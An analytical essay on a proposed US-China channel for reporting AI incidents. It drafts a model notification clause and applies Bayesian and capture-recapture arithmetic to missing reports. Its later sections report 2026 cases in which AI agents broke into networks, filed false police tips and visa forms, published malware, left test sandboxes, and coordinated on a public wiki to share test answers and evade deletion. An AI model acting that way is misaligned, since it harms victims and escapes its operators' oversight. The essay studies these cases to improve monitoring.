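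Whether a duty is binding and whether anyone checks it are separate choices, and part of this dispute comes from treating them as one. The 1971 and 1986 agreements are binding, but nobody checks compliance. The same is true of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies, which has no inspectors. It requires the two sides to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés and to meet every year. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two sides also used the channel for complaints when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials protested to the Soviet attaché about six alleged violations in eight days. After two more, the head of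 the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022).

Lehman was praising his own service's agreement, and other things had changed since the 1960s. More importantly, both crews know when their ships collide, so neither navy could have hidden a collision from the other. We can therefore learn little from the agreement's record about incidents that only one side can see.

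For those incidents a purely voluntary channel is too weak, because a government that omits an incident breaks no promise. The injured side can't cite a violation, so it can penalise concealment only by expressing annoyance. A binding duty to notify, with wide discretion over detail, would make each government reveal few additional secrets. Binding duties to send a return and to answer questions would make it reveal even fewer. China accepted a duty to answer when the current health regulations took effect in 2007, but it owes those answers to an international organisation, not to its main rival. The precedents can't settle whether it would accept the same duty to Washington, which is a political question.

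### A model clause

A short text that follows from these choices might read as follows.

1. **Duty to notify.** Each government notifies the other when it has reason to suspect that an AI system under the control of a person, company or agency in its jurisdiction has (a) entered a computer network in the other country without authorisation, (b) escaped its operator's control and may reach the other country, or (c) caused death, serious injury or the failure of an essential service there. It does not wait for proof of cause or harm.
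2. **Time and content.** The first notice goes out within 24 hours after any agency of the government learns of the event. It gives what the government then knows about the time, the network, the signs of the system and the way to stop it. Updates follow every three days until the event is over. A notice about a military system may stop there. Each government requires companies to tell it within 24 hours of discovering such an event.
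3. **Use of notices.** The receiving government may give the signs and the remedy to anyone at risk and keeps the rest confidential. It does not use a notice to penalise the sender or the company. A government that knowingly conceals an event loses this protection for that event.
4. **Near misses.** Twice a year, technical staff exchange summaries of near misses without company names.
5. **Quarterly return.** A named official signs a statement of how many notices the government sent, or that it knows of no event that required one. The statement lists the agencies and companies that the government asked and those that did not reply.
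6. **Questions.** Either government may ask about a specific event, giving the date, the place and any traces it can share. The other acknowledges the question within 24 hours. Within 72 hours of receiving it, the other answers that the system is under its jurisdiction, that it has found no link and what it checked, or that it is still looking and when it will reply. If the system is under its jurisdiction and still active, it has the operator stop it at once.

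Suppose that at noon on a Monday an AI agent that a company in Texas is testing gets into the appointments network of a hospital in Chengdu. Nobody is hurt, but article 1(a) still requires notification. The company's engineers find the connection at noon on Tuesday and have until noon on Wednesday to tell Washington. If they use the whole day, Washington has until noon on Thursday to notify Beijing. The hospital then gets the addresses the agent used and instructions for blocking it. It does not get information about the model's capabilities, and Beijing is not allowed to cite the notice as grounds for banning the company's products.

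The hospital may notice first. China's one-hour rule would alert the authorities quickly, so Beijing could send its question on Monday evening, with the intruder's addresses attached. Washington has to acknowledge the question by Tuesday evening and answer it by Thursday evening. The company in Texas may first learn from that question that its agent got out.

If Washington does not report an incident, the quarterly return helps explain why. If the company involved told Washington it had no incidents, it lied to its own government, and Washington can show Beijing the inquiry and the false reply. If a federal agency knew about the incident on Wednesday and the official still signed that no notice was due, the fault lies inside the American government, whether the official lied or the agency never passed the news on. If the return listed the company as not having replied, Beijing would have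 known earlier that the American account was incomplete.

The clause is much less effective if the agent never leaves the company's servers. Article 1(b) applies only if the agent has escaped its operator's control and might reach China, and the company and Washington alone judge whether it meets those conditions. The clause also fails when nobody can tell who was running the agent, as with a modified copy of an open-weight model on a rented server. If Beijing asks and Washington replies that it has found no link, Beijing has a dated denial and a list of what Washington checked, but it needs its own evidence to know whether the denial is true.

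## Judging what an absence of reports shows

In most quarters neither government will have a specific incident to ask about. An analyst in Washington will have a report from Beijing that nothing notifiable happened, or no message at all, and will have to tell her superiors how likely it is that something happened anyway. Veterinary officials face the same problem when a country that exports cattle must persuade its trading partners that its herds are free of an infection its surveys have not found. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that proving this would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Officials instead calculate how likely their surveys were to find the infection if it was there, and an analyst can do the same for AI incidents.

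### Updating on silence

She begins with p, the chance she gave to a notifiable incident happening that quarter before she knew whether a notification would arrive. The chance that the other government learned of such an incident is d, which covers both the company noticing it and the company passing the news on. The chance that the government then reported it is r. If no notification arrives,

chance of an incident = p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr)

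For example, in 1,000 quarters with p = 0.5, d = 0.8 and r = 0.25, an incident happens in 500, and the government learns of 400 and reports 100. Of the 900 silent quarters, 400 (44 per cent) had an incident. If r is 0.9, the government reports 360 incidents, and 140 of the 640 silent quarters (22 per cent) had one.

The same count shows how many unreported incidents the government concealed and how many it never learned of. When r is 0.25, the government knew of the incident and kept quiet in 300 of the 400 silent quarters that had one. When r is 0.9, it kept quiet about a known incident in only 40 of 140 such quarters and never learned of the incident in the other 100. So most of the incidents missing from a reliable government's reports are ones it never knew about.

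Silence can only lower the estimated chance that an incident occurred or leave it unchanged. If the other government never reports anything, r is zero and the formula gives the starting estimate, p. How far the estimate falls depends heavily on p.

| Chance of an incident before the quarter's silence | After silence, if r = 0.25 | After silence, if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 44% | 22% |
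| 90% | 88% | 72% |

Two analysts who disagree about how accident-prone Chinese laboratories are will therefore still disagree after a quarter without reports. Using a single value of r also obscures the difference between incidents that leave traces abroad and those that stay in a laboratory. If r is 0.05 for laboratory incidents, a quarter without reports lowers a 50 per cent chance that one occurred only to 49 per cent.

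Animal health offers a more encouraging example of the same arithmetic, but only part of it applies to AI incidents. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, asked whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a fox tapeworm that can kill people. They started from even odds and added ten years of negative tests on foxes, pigs, voles and other animals, allowing for a risk each year that the parasite had newly arrived. By the end of 2009, the estimated chance that each country was free of the tapeworm was 98 or 99 per cent. They could combine ten years of tests because the tapeworm stays once it is established, so each year's tests checked much the same claim.

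An AI incident in March may be over by June, in which case a lack of reports in the second quarter is no evidence about the first. The chance that at least one incident has gone unreported therefore grows with each silent quarter. If that chance is 22 per cent in each silent quarter, and the quarters are independent, it is 63 per cent over a silent year.

Nobody has measured d or r for AI incidents between governments. *Undereporting of acute pesticide poisoning in Tanzania* measured similar shares for poisonings by asking farming households directly, and found 112 people who had been poisoned. Only 23 had gone to a health facility, and the facilities' records contained 5 of those, so the official system held 4.5 per cent of the cases. If an incident channel worked that badly, silence would lower a 50 per cent chance of an incident only to 49 per cent. To measure these shares for AI, Washington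 would need a set of incidents that it had discovered without Beijing's help, which it could then compare with Beijing's notifications.

### Testing an empty year

An analyst can also calculate how likely a year without notifications would be. Suppose notifiable incidents happen independently of one another at an average of m a year, and the other government reports a share s of them. The chance of a year with no notifications is then e^(−ms), where e is about 2.718. If the analyst expects four incidents a year and full reporting, that chance is about 2 per cent. If the government reports only a quarter of them, it is about 37 per cent.

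A year with no reports is therefore 20 times as likely under quarter reporting as under full reporting. If the analyst thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now be 95 per cent sure of quarter reporting. That confidence depends on the expected figure of four.

| Notifiable incidents expected | Chance of an empty year, full reporting | Chance of an empty year, one-quarter reporting |
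|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 78% |
| 4 | 2% | 37% |
| 12 | under 0.01% | 5% |

The 37 per cent appears twice in the table because the calculation depends only on m multiplied by s. One incident a year with full reporting and four a year with one-quarter reporting give the same chance of an empty year. An analyst cannot tell these cases apart, however many empty years there are, without learning the rate from another source.

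She could estimate how many incidents to expect from the rate in a comparable country. Suppose the American public record shows ten notifiable incidents in a year, and Chinese laboratories use 40 per cent as much computing power to run agents. If incidents are proportional to computing power, she should expect four in China. The number of agents in use, or the hours they spend connected to outside networks, would track the risk more closely. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that for most kinds of AI harm such data does not exist or is not public.

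They also warn that a raw count combines how readily people report, how widely people use AI, and how often each use does harm. Scaling by computing power adjusts only for the amount of use. The American figure of ten leaves out incidents that never became public, so the true rate may be higher. Chinese laboratories may be more or less careful than American ones, and they may give their agents different tasks. The expected number of reports also depends on what triggers notification, since a ministry that reads "serious" narrowly can expect one notifiable incident where Washington expects four.

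Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate a middle value and a factor by which it could be too high or too low. If an estimate of four incidents a year could be wrong by a factor of four, the true rate very probably lies between 1 and 16. Averaging over that uncertainty raises the chance of a year with no reports from 2 per cent to about 6 per cent if the state reports every incident, but leaves it near 37 per cent if the state reports only a quarter of them. A year with no reports then favours quarter reporting over full reporting by about 6 to 1, down from 20 to 1. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range covers more than a factor of 100.

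Researchers designing a veterinary survey don't have to guess the true infection rate. They choose the lowest rate they want to be able to rule out, called the design prevalence. Wahlström and colleagues based theirs on rates in countries that had the tapeworm. For pigs they used a tenth of the lowest rate reported elsewhere, which was 0.1 per cent on the Japanese island of Hokkaido. Varying these choices changed the results noticeably. They also assumed that meat inspectors would spot only about one infected liver in ten, partly because inspectors in a country that has never had the parasite do not know what to look for. A ministry that has never handled an escaped AI agent may have the same difficulty recognising one.

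Two governments could also agree on a design rate for AI incidents. If they chose one incident a year, there would be a 37 per cent chance of a year with no reports even under full reporting, so one empty year would show very little. The chance of three empty years in a row would be 5 per cent, but by then the technology and perhaps the officials would have changed.

Incidents may also come in bursts, although the formula assumes they are independent. A flaw in one widely used agent could cause four incidents in a month and then none for a long time. If incidents came in bursts of four, with one burst a year on average, the chance of a year without reports would be 37 per cent even under full reporting. That is the same chance as if incidents were independent and only a quarter were reported. A government that knows its rival is looking for years without reports can also send a single notification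 about something trivial. With four independent incidents expected a year and full reporting, the chance of one notification or none is about 9 per cent, which most analysts would not find alarming.

### Estimating the total from two lists

When some incidents are known, an analyst can estimate how many remain unknown. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen developed the method, now called capture-recapture, in the 1890s to count plaice in a fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch is roughly the share of all the fish that were caught the first time.

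Lists of incidents can replace the catches in a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose one list has 30 incidents, another has 20, and 6 are on both. The first list contains 30 per cent of the incidents on the second. If it also contains 30 per cent of all incidents, the total is 100. The two lists name 44 different incidents, so about 56 are on neither. Chapman's correction for small numbers adds one to each list and to the overlap, then subtracts one from the result, giving 31 × 21 / 7 − 1 = 92. Chance matters a lot with lists this short. The uncorrected estimate would be 120 with 5 shared incidents and about 86 with 7.

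*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the method assumes every item is equally likely to be caught. The lists must also be independent, so that being on one doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Newsworthy incidents break both conditions. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 20 well known and 80 obscure. Each list has 15 of the well-known incidents, and the first also has 15 obscure ones and the second 5. The lists still have 30 and 20 entries, but they now share about 12, nearly all of them well known. The formula therefore gives 50, half the true total.

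An analyst who could separate the two groups would estimate each one separately and get the right totals, 20 and 80. But the lists would share only about one obscure incident. If by chance they shared two, the estimate for that group would be 38, and if they shared none, the simple formula would give no answer. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap is too small when the lists specialise in different languages, or when they describe the same incident differently and the analyst fails to match the entries.

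Researchers have tested the method on deaths at work in Norway. Employers there must notify the Labour Inspection Authority when an accident kills an employee, so its register ought to be complete. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, found 171 deaths in it for 2000 to 2003, leaving out industries such as shipping and offshore oil. The mortality register, which relies on death certificates, had 141, of which 98 were also in the inspectorate's register. These counts give an estimate of 246 deaths in total. Public compensation claims included 158 deaths, 102 of them in the inspectorate's register, which gives an estimate of 265.

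Gjertsen and colleagues then merged these registers with a fourth, from private insurers, and counted 246 different deaths. The inspectorate had only 70 per cent of them, despite the legal duty to report, and an earlier study had found that it missed deaths in road traffic, health services and the armed forces. The match with the first estimate is good evidence that two imperfect lists can be used to estimate how much one of them omits. It doesn't prove that 246 is the true figure, because the merged count would omit any death missing from all four registers. The Norwegian researchers could also match records by national identity number, and AI incidents have no similar identifier.

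Swedish data on workplace injuries give some reason to hope that serious cases are less likely to go unreported. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compares 70,063 injuries in the official register for 2013 with 44,075 in an insurer's records, of which 31,189 matched. By the simple formula, about 99,000 injuries happened and about 16 per cent were on neither list. The share on neither list was 3.4 per cent for injuries that put people in hospital and 18.1 per cent for those where the worker sought no specialist care. Under-reporting was higher among workers in insecure jobs at every level of severity. Severe AI incidents may likewise be harder to miss when they hurt people in public, though not when they happen in a secret programme.

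For the US-China channel, one list would be Beijing's notifications and the other the Chinese incidents that Washington found for itself. In the example with 30 and 20 entries, Beijing had also reported 6 of the 20 incidents on Washington's list, which suggests that it reported 30 per cent of its incidents. The method fails if Beijing sends nothing, which is the case that worries analysts most. The overlap is then zero, so the simple formula has no answer and Chapman's version returns only the number of incidents that Washington found.

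### What the public databases count

A public database is the most obvious place to look for a second list. Volunteers submit news articles, legal filings and other material to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors sort these into incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM takes clusters of news articles from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models then identify which clusters describe an incident, meaning actual harm, or a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

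When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, AIID had 1,460 incidents, while AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The gap partly reflects how the databases work. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of the same incident can appear as a new incident. Its hazards also include things that few people would report to a foreign government. For example, OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* lists the two countries' talks on AI during Trump's visit to China as a hazard.

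Entries also vary in how many incidents they cover, so a count of entries in either the OECD database or AIID is mostly a count of news stories. OECD's entry *Driver Overreliance on AI-Assisted Driving Leads to Accidents in China* (2025) covers several crashes. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. They estimated that those entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, almost all from entries that summarised statements about large numbers of users.

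Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and disclose it, and then the people running the database have to pick up the report and judge that it fits the definition. Because losses multiply across the steps, about 26 per cent of a country's incidents reach the database if 80 per cent survive each step, but fewer than 2 per cent do if 50 per cent survive each step. A fairly modest difference at every step would thus make one country appear to have about 17 times as many incidents as another with the same number.

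Language accounts for some of the difference. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that AIID's sources are almost all English-language media, and that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report. A single volunteer can also supply most of the reports on a case. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries account for 60 per cent of incidents in AIAAIC, a third public database. It also found that AIID's entries mostly concern American companies' systems. An incident in Chengdu that only local newspapers cover may never reach either database.

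Outlets in different countries also choose different subjects. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that Israeli and Indian outlets gave a much smaller share of their AI-risk coverage to social, economic and environmental risks than American, British, South African and Australian outlets did. Such differences arise even among countries with a fairly free press.

Nobody seems to have measured how much censorship alone reduces the number of entries for China, but individual entries give some indication. Two of the entries in AI Incident Database's *Chinese citizens* concern fraud and deepfakes. In one of them, the authorities had already prosecuted the offenders, so the news also reported a success for the state. OECD's *China's AI Surveillance Platform Tracks Foreigners and Journalists* (2026) describes a case that became public because foreign journalists found their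 own profiles in a police-style tracking system. Both kinds of incident reached the news in ways that an escape inside a Chinese laboratory could not, unless the company or an insider spoke.

The American record also has gaps where secrecy applies. According to AI Incident Database's *Government of China*, a US special operations analyst reportedly used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study intelligence on a Chinese ship, and the resulting report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The channel exists for near misses like this one, and the database has only one report of it.

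Trends over time have similar problems. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count about 2,700 AIM records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026, but they warn that an increase in records is not the same as an increase in incidents. News coverage grows when the public is interested in AI and shrinks as particular failures become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that, on balance, under-reporting outweighs the extra attention.

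Treating AIID and AIM as the two lists would not give a reliable world total. The two databases probably share many of their sources, as Mengesha and colleagues note, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) confirms that AIID, AIM and AIAAIC all rely mainly on English-language material. A well-covered American incident will be on both lists and a little-noticed Chinese one on neither, which makes the estimate too low. AIM's duplicate entries raise it by an unknown amount. At best, the total would describe incidents that could have made the English-language news, which leaves out most of what one government might want to hide from another.

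### What the figures can support

Suppose that the channel opens, a year passes, and Washington hears nothing from Beijing. Three explanations fit equally well.

- China had one notifiable incident a year on average, and Beijing reports all of them.
- China had four a year, and Beijing learns of only a quarter but reports those.
- China had four a year, and Beijing learns of all of them but reports only a quarter.

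Under each explanation, the chance of a year with no reports is 37 per cent, so the lack of reports doesn't change the analyst's odds between them. Only the third explanation could involve concealment, and it could also reflect a narrow reading of the rule on which incidents must be reported. If she has good grounds for expecting at least four incidents, she can say that full reporting is unlikely, but not who failed to report or why.

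Aviation also gives reason for caution in inferring a motive from missing reports. Airlines and their regulators have long investigated accidents under rules that nearly every country accepts. Yet a paper for the UN's aviation agency, cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), found that only 57 per cent of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. The paper attributed the gap to a lack of investigators and resources and to uneven compliance with the rules. In most such cases the crash was public knowledge, so a missing report often means that an office is short of staff.

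Estimates are more useful for comparing one period with another. If the second list comes from the same sources each year and the share of its entries that Beijing had notified falls from 60 to 20 per cent, something has probably changed, even if neither figure is accurate. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals because a constant bias affects both years alike. The comparison fails if the sources change, for instance because Washington improves its detection and starts finding incidents that Beijing never knew about.

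*Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* describes how the EU stopped recognising countries as free of classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, because this could not be proved with certainty. The EU now recognises a "negligible risk", judged from the number of animals tested, the design prevalence and the accuracy of the test. An official who receives no incident reports from another state could make the same kind of judgement and state the assumptions behind it.

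How much risk to accept depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Meletis and colleagues multiply the chance of missing an infection by the damage that would follow, and compare the result with the effort of looking harder. Suppose that sending Beijing a question does one unit of harm in lost goodwill and staff time, and that overlooking an incident does ten. Washington should ask whenever the chance of an unreported incident is above 10 per cent, provided that asking would bring the incident to light. It should therefore ask if the chance is 22 per cent, as in the first calculation, but not if it is the 3 per cent that follows from a low starting estimate. A false accusation does much more harm than an unnecessary question, and both probabilities are far too low to justify an accusation.

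## Finding incidents without the other government's help

Washington can ask Beijing about an unreported incident, or estimate how many others there are, only if it has found some incidents without Beijing's help. The evidence could come from foreign victims, security companies, volunteers searching the web, people who test released models, insiders or spies. There seems to be no public case yet of such evidence exposing a Chinese AI incident that Beijing had kept from Washington. The American cases of 2026 are the best available test of these sources, because the companies involved later published dates showing who found what and when.

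### Who noticed first in 2026

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the platform's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's own monitoring software had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company could tell that an autonomous system was responsible because the attacker had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived machines. It did not know which model the system ran on, and it reported the intrusion to the police without naming a culprit.

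OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about agents inside its network led OpenAI to search its records, where it found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had found its agents using for storage. Neither company could have been sure of the connection without the other's records.

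In Australia, the victim did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents tabled in parliament, dates it to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying that it spent the time between those two dates "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff read it almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office on 19 September.

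OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review had found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. The company told the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to less serious cases, which it published in October. In one, its Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness account of an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police through a web form. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the police website's spam filter stopped the message before any detective saw it. PJ Media also dates 19 of the 20 visa forms to August 2025, while UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report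 incidents* gives only the month.

Much less information is available about Google. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article on the Medicare case, mentions that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which is wrong if Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April. It does not say who discovered the access or when the companies learned of it.

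| Incident | When it happened | Who recognised it first | When the affected party was told | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Anthropic models in three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
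| Anthropic model's false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| Anthropic model's visa forms | May, and August of a disputed year | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | Over four months for the May form |
| Google's Gemini in three companies | May | Not established | Not established | Unknown |

Some accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, give the delay in Australia as 84 days because it was still 18 June in California when the agent got in.

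Once a company knew what had happened, the time it took to notify others varied widely. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations in July and nine to notify the Philadelphia police, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia. But most of the delay in the Anthropic cases, and about two-thirds of it in the Australian one, came before the company knew. A deadline that starts when a government agency learns of an incident would not have shortened that part of the delay.

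Chinese companies may not publish such accounts. If the two American companies had published nothing, Hugging Face would still have announced an intrusion by an AI system of unknown origin. So far as the published accounts show, nobody outside would have known about the Medicare breach, the three organisations, the police tip or the visa forms. Outsiders would have found one of the five incidents whose discovery is documented, without knowing whose system was responsible. They would probably find a smaller share of all incidents, because the table omits those that nobody found.

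### What victims and security companies can see

A victim can discover a break-in within days, and a large technology company with round-the-clock monitoring is more likely to notice one than a small company. Identifying the source is harder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent requests through a public screenshot service and another company's cloud software, and used real users' credentials. If a Chinese laboratory's agents had done the same to an American hospital, the hospital's logs might show traffic from a server in Virginia and a login by one of its doctors.

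Logs are still useful long after an incident. When Australia's Medicare agency received OpenAI's email, its security staff searched logs from almost three months earlier to check whether the agent had done more than the company admitted, although those logs had not led them to the breach. Governments that want this kind of evidence need hospitals and agencies to keep their logs for a year or so, which costs much less than monitoring them continuously.

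The victim's own government may also delay reporting an incident. Australian officials first rated the impact of the Medicare incident as "low", and the head of information security at the Medicare agency planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. An allied government that behaved the same way could hold the only evidence of a Chinese incident for weeks before telling Washington, or never tell it.

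Security companies and the operators of shared services can compare many victims, though they see less of each one. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's scanner, from which the model stole credentials. There is no sign that anyone at PyPI knew an AI model had written the package. Operators remove malicious packages all the time, so an analyst would need some reason to single this one out.

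Internet addresses and account names can suggest who was responsible for an incident, but they don't prove it. The Next Web makes this point about another OpenAI case, in which traffic came from Microsoft's cloud and many of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, and many companies rent space in the same cloud. A criminal, or a third country hoping to start a quarrel, could likewise rent servers in Hangzhou and call an account "DeepSeekResearcher".

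### People who went looking

The DseWiki case is the clearest example of outsiders finding an AI incident. In May 2026, agents began leaving notes for one another on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. They appeared to be sharing answers to a timed test. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits and that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

A moderator of the German wiki used by OpenAI's agents noticed their edits on 2 June but took them for spam and cleaned them up, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* says instead that nobody noticed until late August. When a moderator later deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ". The affected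 party had all the evidence but did not consider that it might be looking at an AI incident.

Prompted by the Hugging Face attack, four independent researchers suspected that agents allowed only to read the web might be able to write to old websites that accept changes through an ordinary page request. They asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 which kinds of software had this weakness, and its answers included early wikis. They then searched such sites for odd edits. After they published their findings on 4 September, other volunteers quickly found more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One of the four researchers told Fortune (2026) that the agents had been active before and after the period covered in the first report.

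Governments could pay for such searches, and the method should work on Chinese agents that reach the open web. But it is slow, taking about three months here, and it depends on careless agents and on pages surviving. A swarm that used random names on a site that deletes its history would have left little to find. Searchers can also reach only public pages. The research laboratory Transluce recorded a failed and fairly crude attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumed to be OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. This kind of search would have missed a successful attack that left no public trace.

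### News, social media and the example of disease

Monitoring services that read the news mostly find incidents that others have already found. The OECD's monitor dates its entry for the German wiki incident 4 September, the day the press broke the story. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start of the incident in May 2023, three years too early. An analyst comparing that date with a notification from another government would conclude that the two sources described different events.

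Social media can be faster because users post what they see. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which examined more than 180,000 conversations with AI systems shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The study found 698 incidents related to scheming, meaning a system deceived its users or pursued goals they had not set. Reports increased 4.9 times over the six months, perhaps partly because more people used agents or thought such stories worth posting. Users can also fake a transcript or leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour. China blocks X, and a similar study of Chinese platforms would cover only posts that censors had not removed.

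For disease, unofficial sources work much better. The WHO has said that more than 60 per cent of its first reports of outbreaks come from them. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian system that searches news reports in several languages, was the first to pick up 56 per cent of the 578 outbreaks that the WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about cases of pneumonia in Wuhan on the city health commission's website. The same day the WHO's monitoring system picked up a post about the cases on ProMED, a mailing list for disease experts. China had not notified the WHO, which asked for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January.

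Systems for detecting disease outbreaks work because sick people go to doctors, who know that an unusual cluster of cases matters and can talk to one another. But a hospital whose network fails cannot tell from the failure that an AI agent caused it, and no profession routinely looks for such cases.

### Testing the models themselves

Foreign researchers can test a model for dangerous tendencies without anyone's permission if its developer publishes the weights. According to Colville, the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in August in an environment that mistakenly let it reach a list of websites. The model went straight to the code-sharing site GitHub. In late September, Alibaba's AI unit published a comparison of its Qwen3.8 with three competitors' models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to look for answers. Qwen3.8 also tried, but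 the researchers did not measure whether any attempt succeeded.

Such tests can begin within hours of a model's release and can show an analyst which laboratories to worry about, but they cannot show that an incident happened. They may also be run on the wrong model. An internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and another internal model entered the Medicare portal. If a Chinese laboratory had the same kind of accident with an unreleased model, outsiders could not download that model to test it.

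Test results also depend on whether the model treats its surroundings as real. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation, partly because its computer showed the year 2026. Anthropic's newest model recognised that its target was real and stopped. A foreign tester cannot easily reproduce the instructions and misconfigured machines that led a model to misbehave inside its developer's network, so a model that behaves well in the test may already have misbehaved there.

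### Whistleblowers

Insiders can establish who knew about an incident, which outside evidence rarely shows. The four researchers found the German wiki without any insider. Willison relates that Reuters then quoted two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Reporters can therefore use insiders to tell whether a company missed an incident or withheld it, though in this case OpenAI and the insiders still disagree.

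Whistleblowers would help Washington most in China, where they are especially scarce. Colville writes that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, and that information about emergencies has become harder to find under Xi. An engineer in Beijing who told a foreigner about an AI accident could face prosecution under secrecy laws, and the risk would be greater if the system were military. American employees have more protection and a press that wants their stories. If both governments relied on whistleblowers, Beijing would therefore learn more about American incidents than Washington would about Chinese ones.

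Companies can give some insiders permission to speak. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read test transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's known incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. An outside evaluator with that access could find an incident that stayed within the company, but a foreign government would learn of it only if somebody published the findings or passed them on.

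Defectors have exposed programmes that other intelligence could not confirm. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet research institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a large secret germ-weapons programme. But an insider can also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, and the United States used the claim to argue for war in 2003. He later admitted that he had invented it. An analyst who has only one person's account of an escaped AI model should look for logs, a victim or a second witness before treating it as an incident.

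### Satellites and intercepted messages

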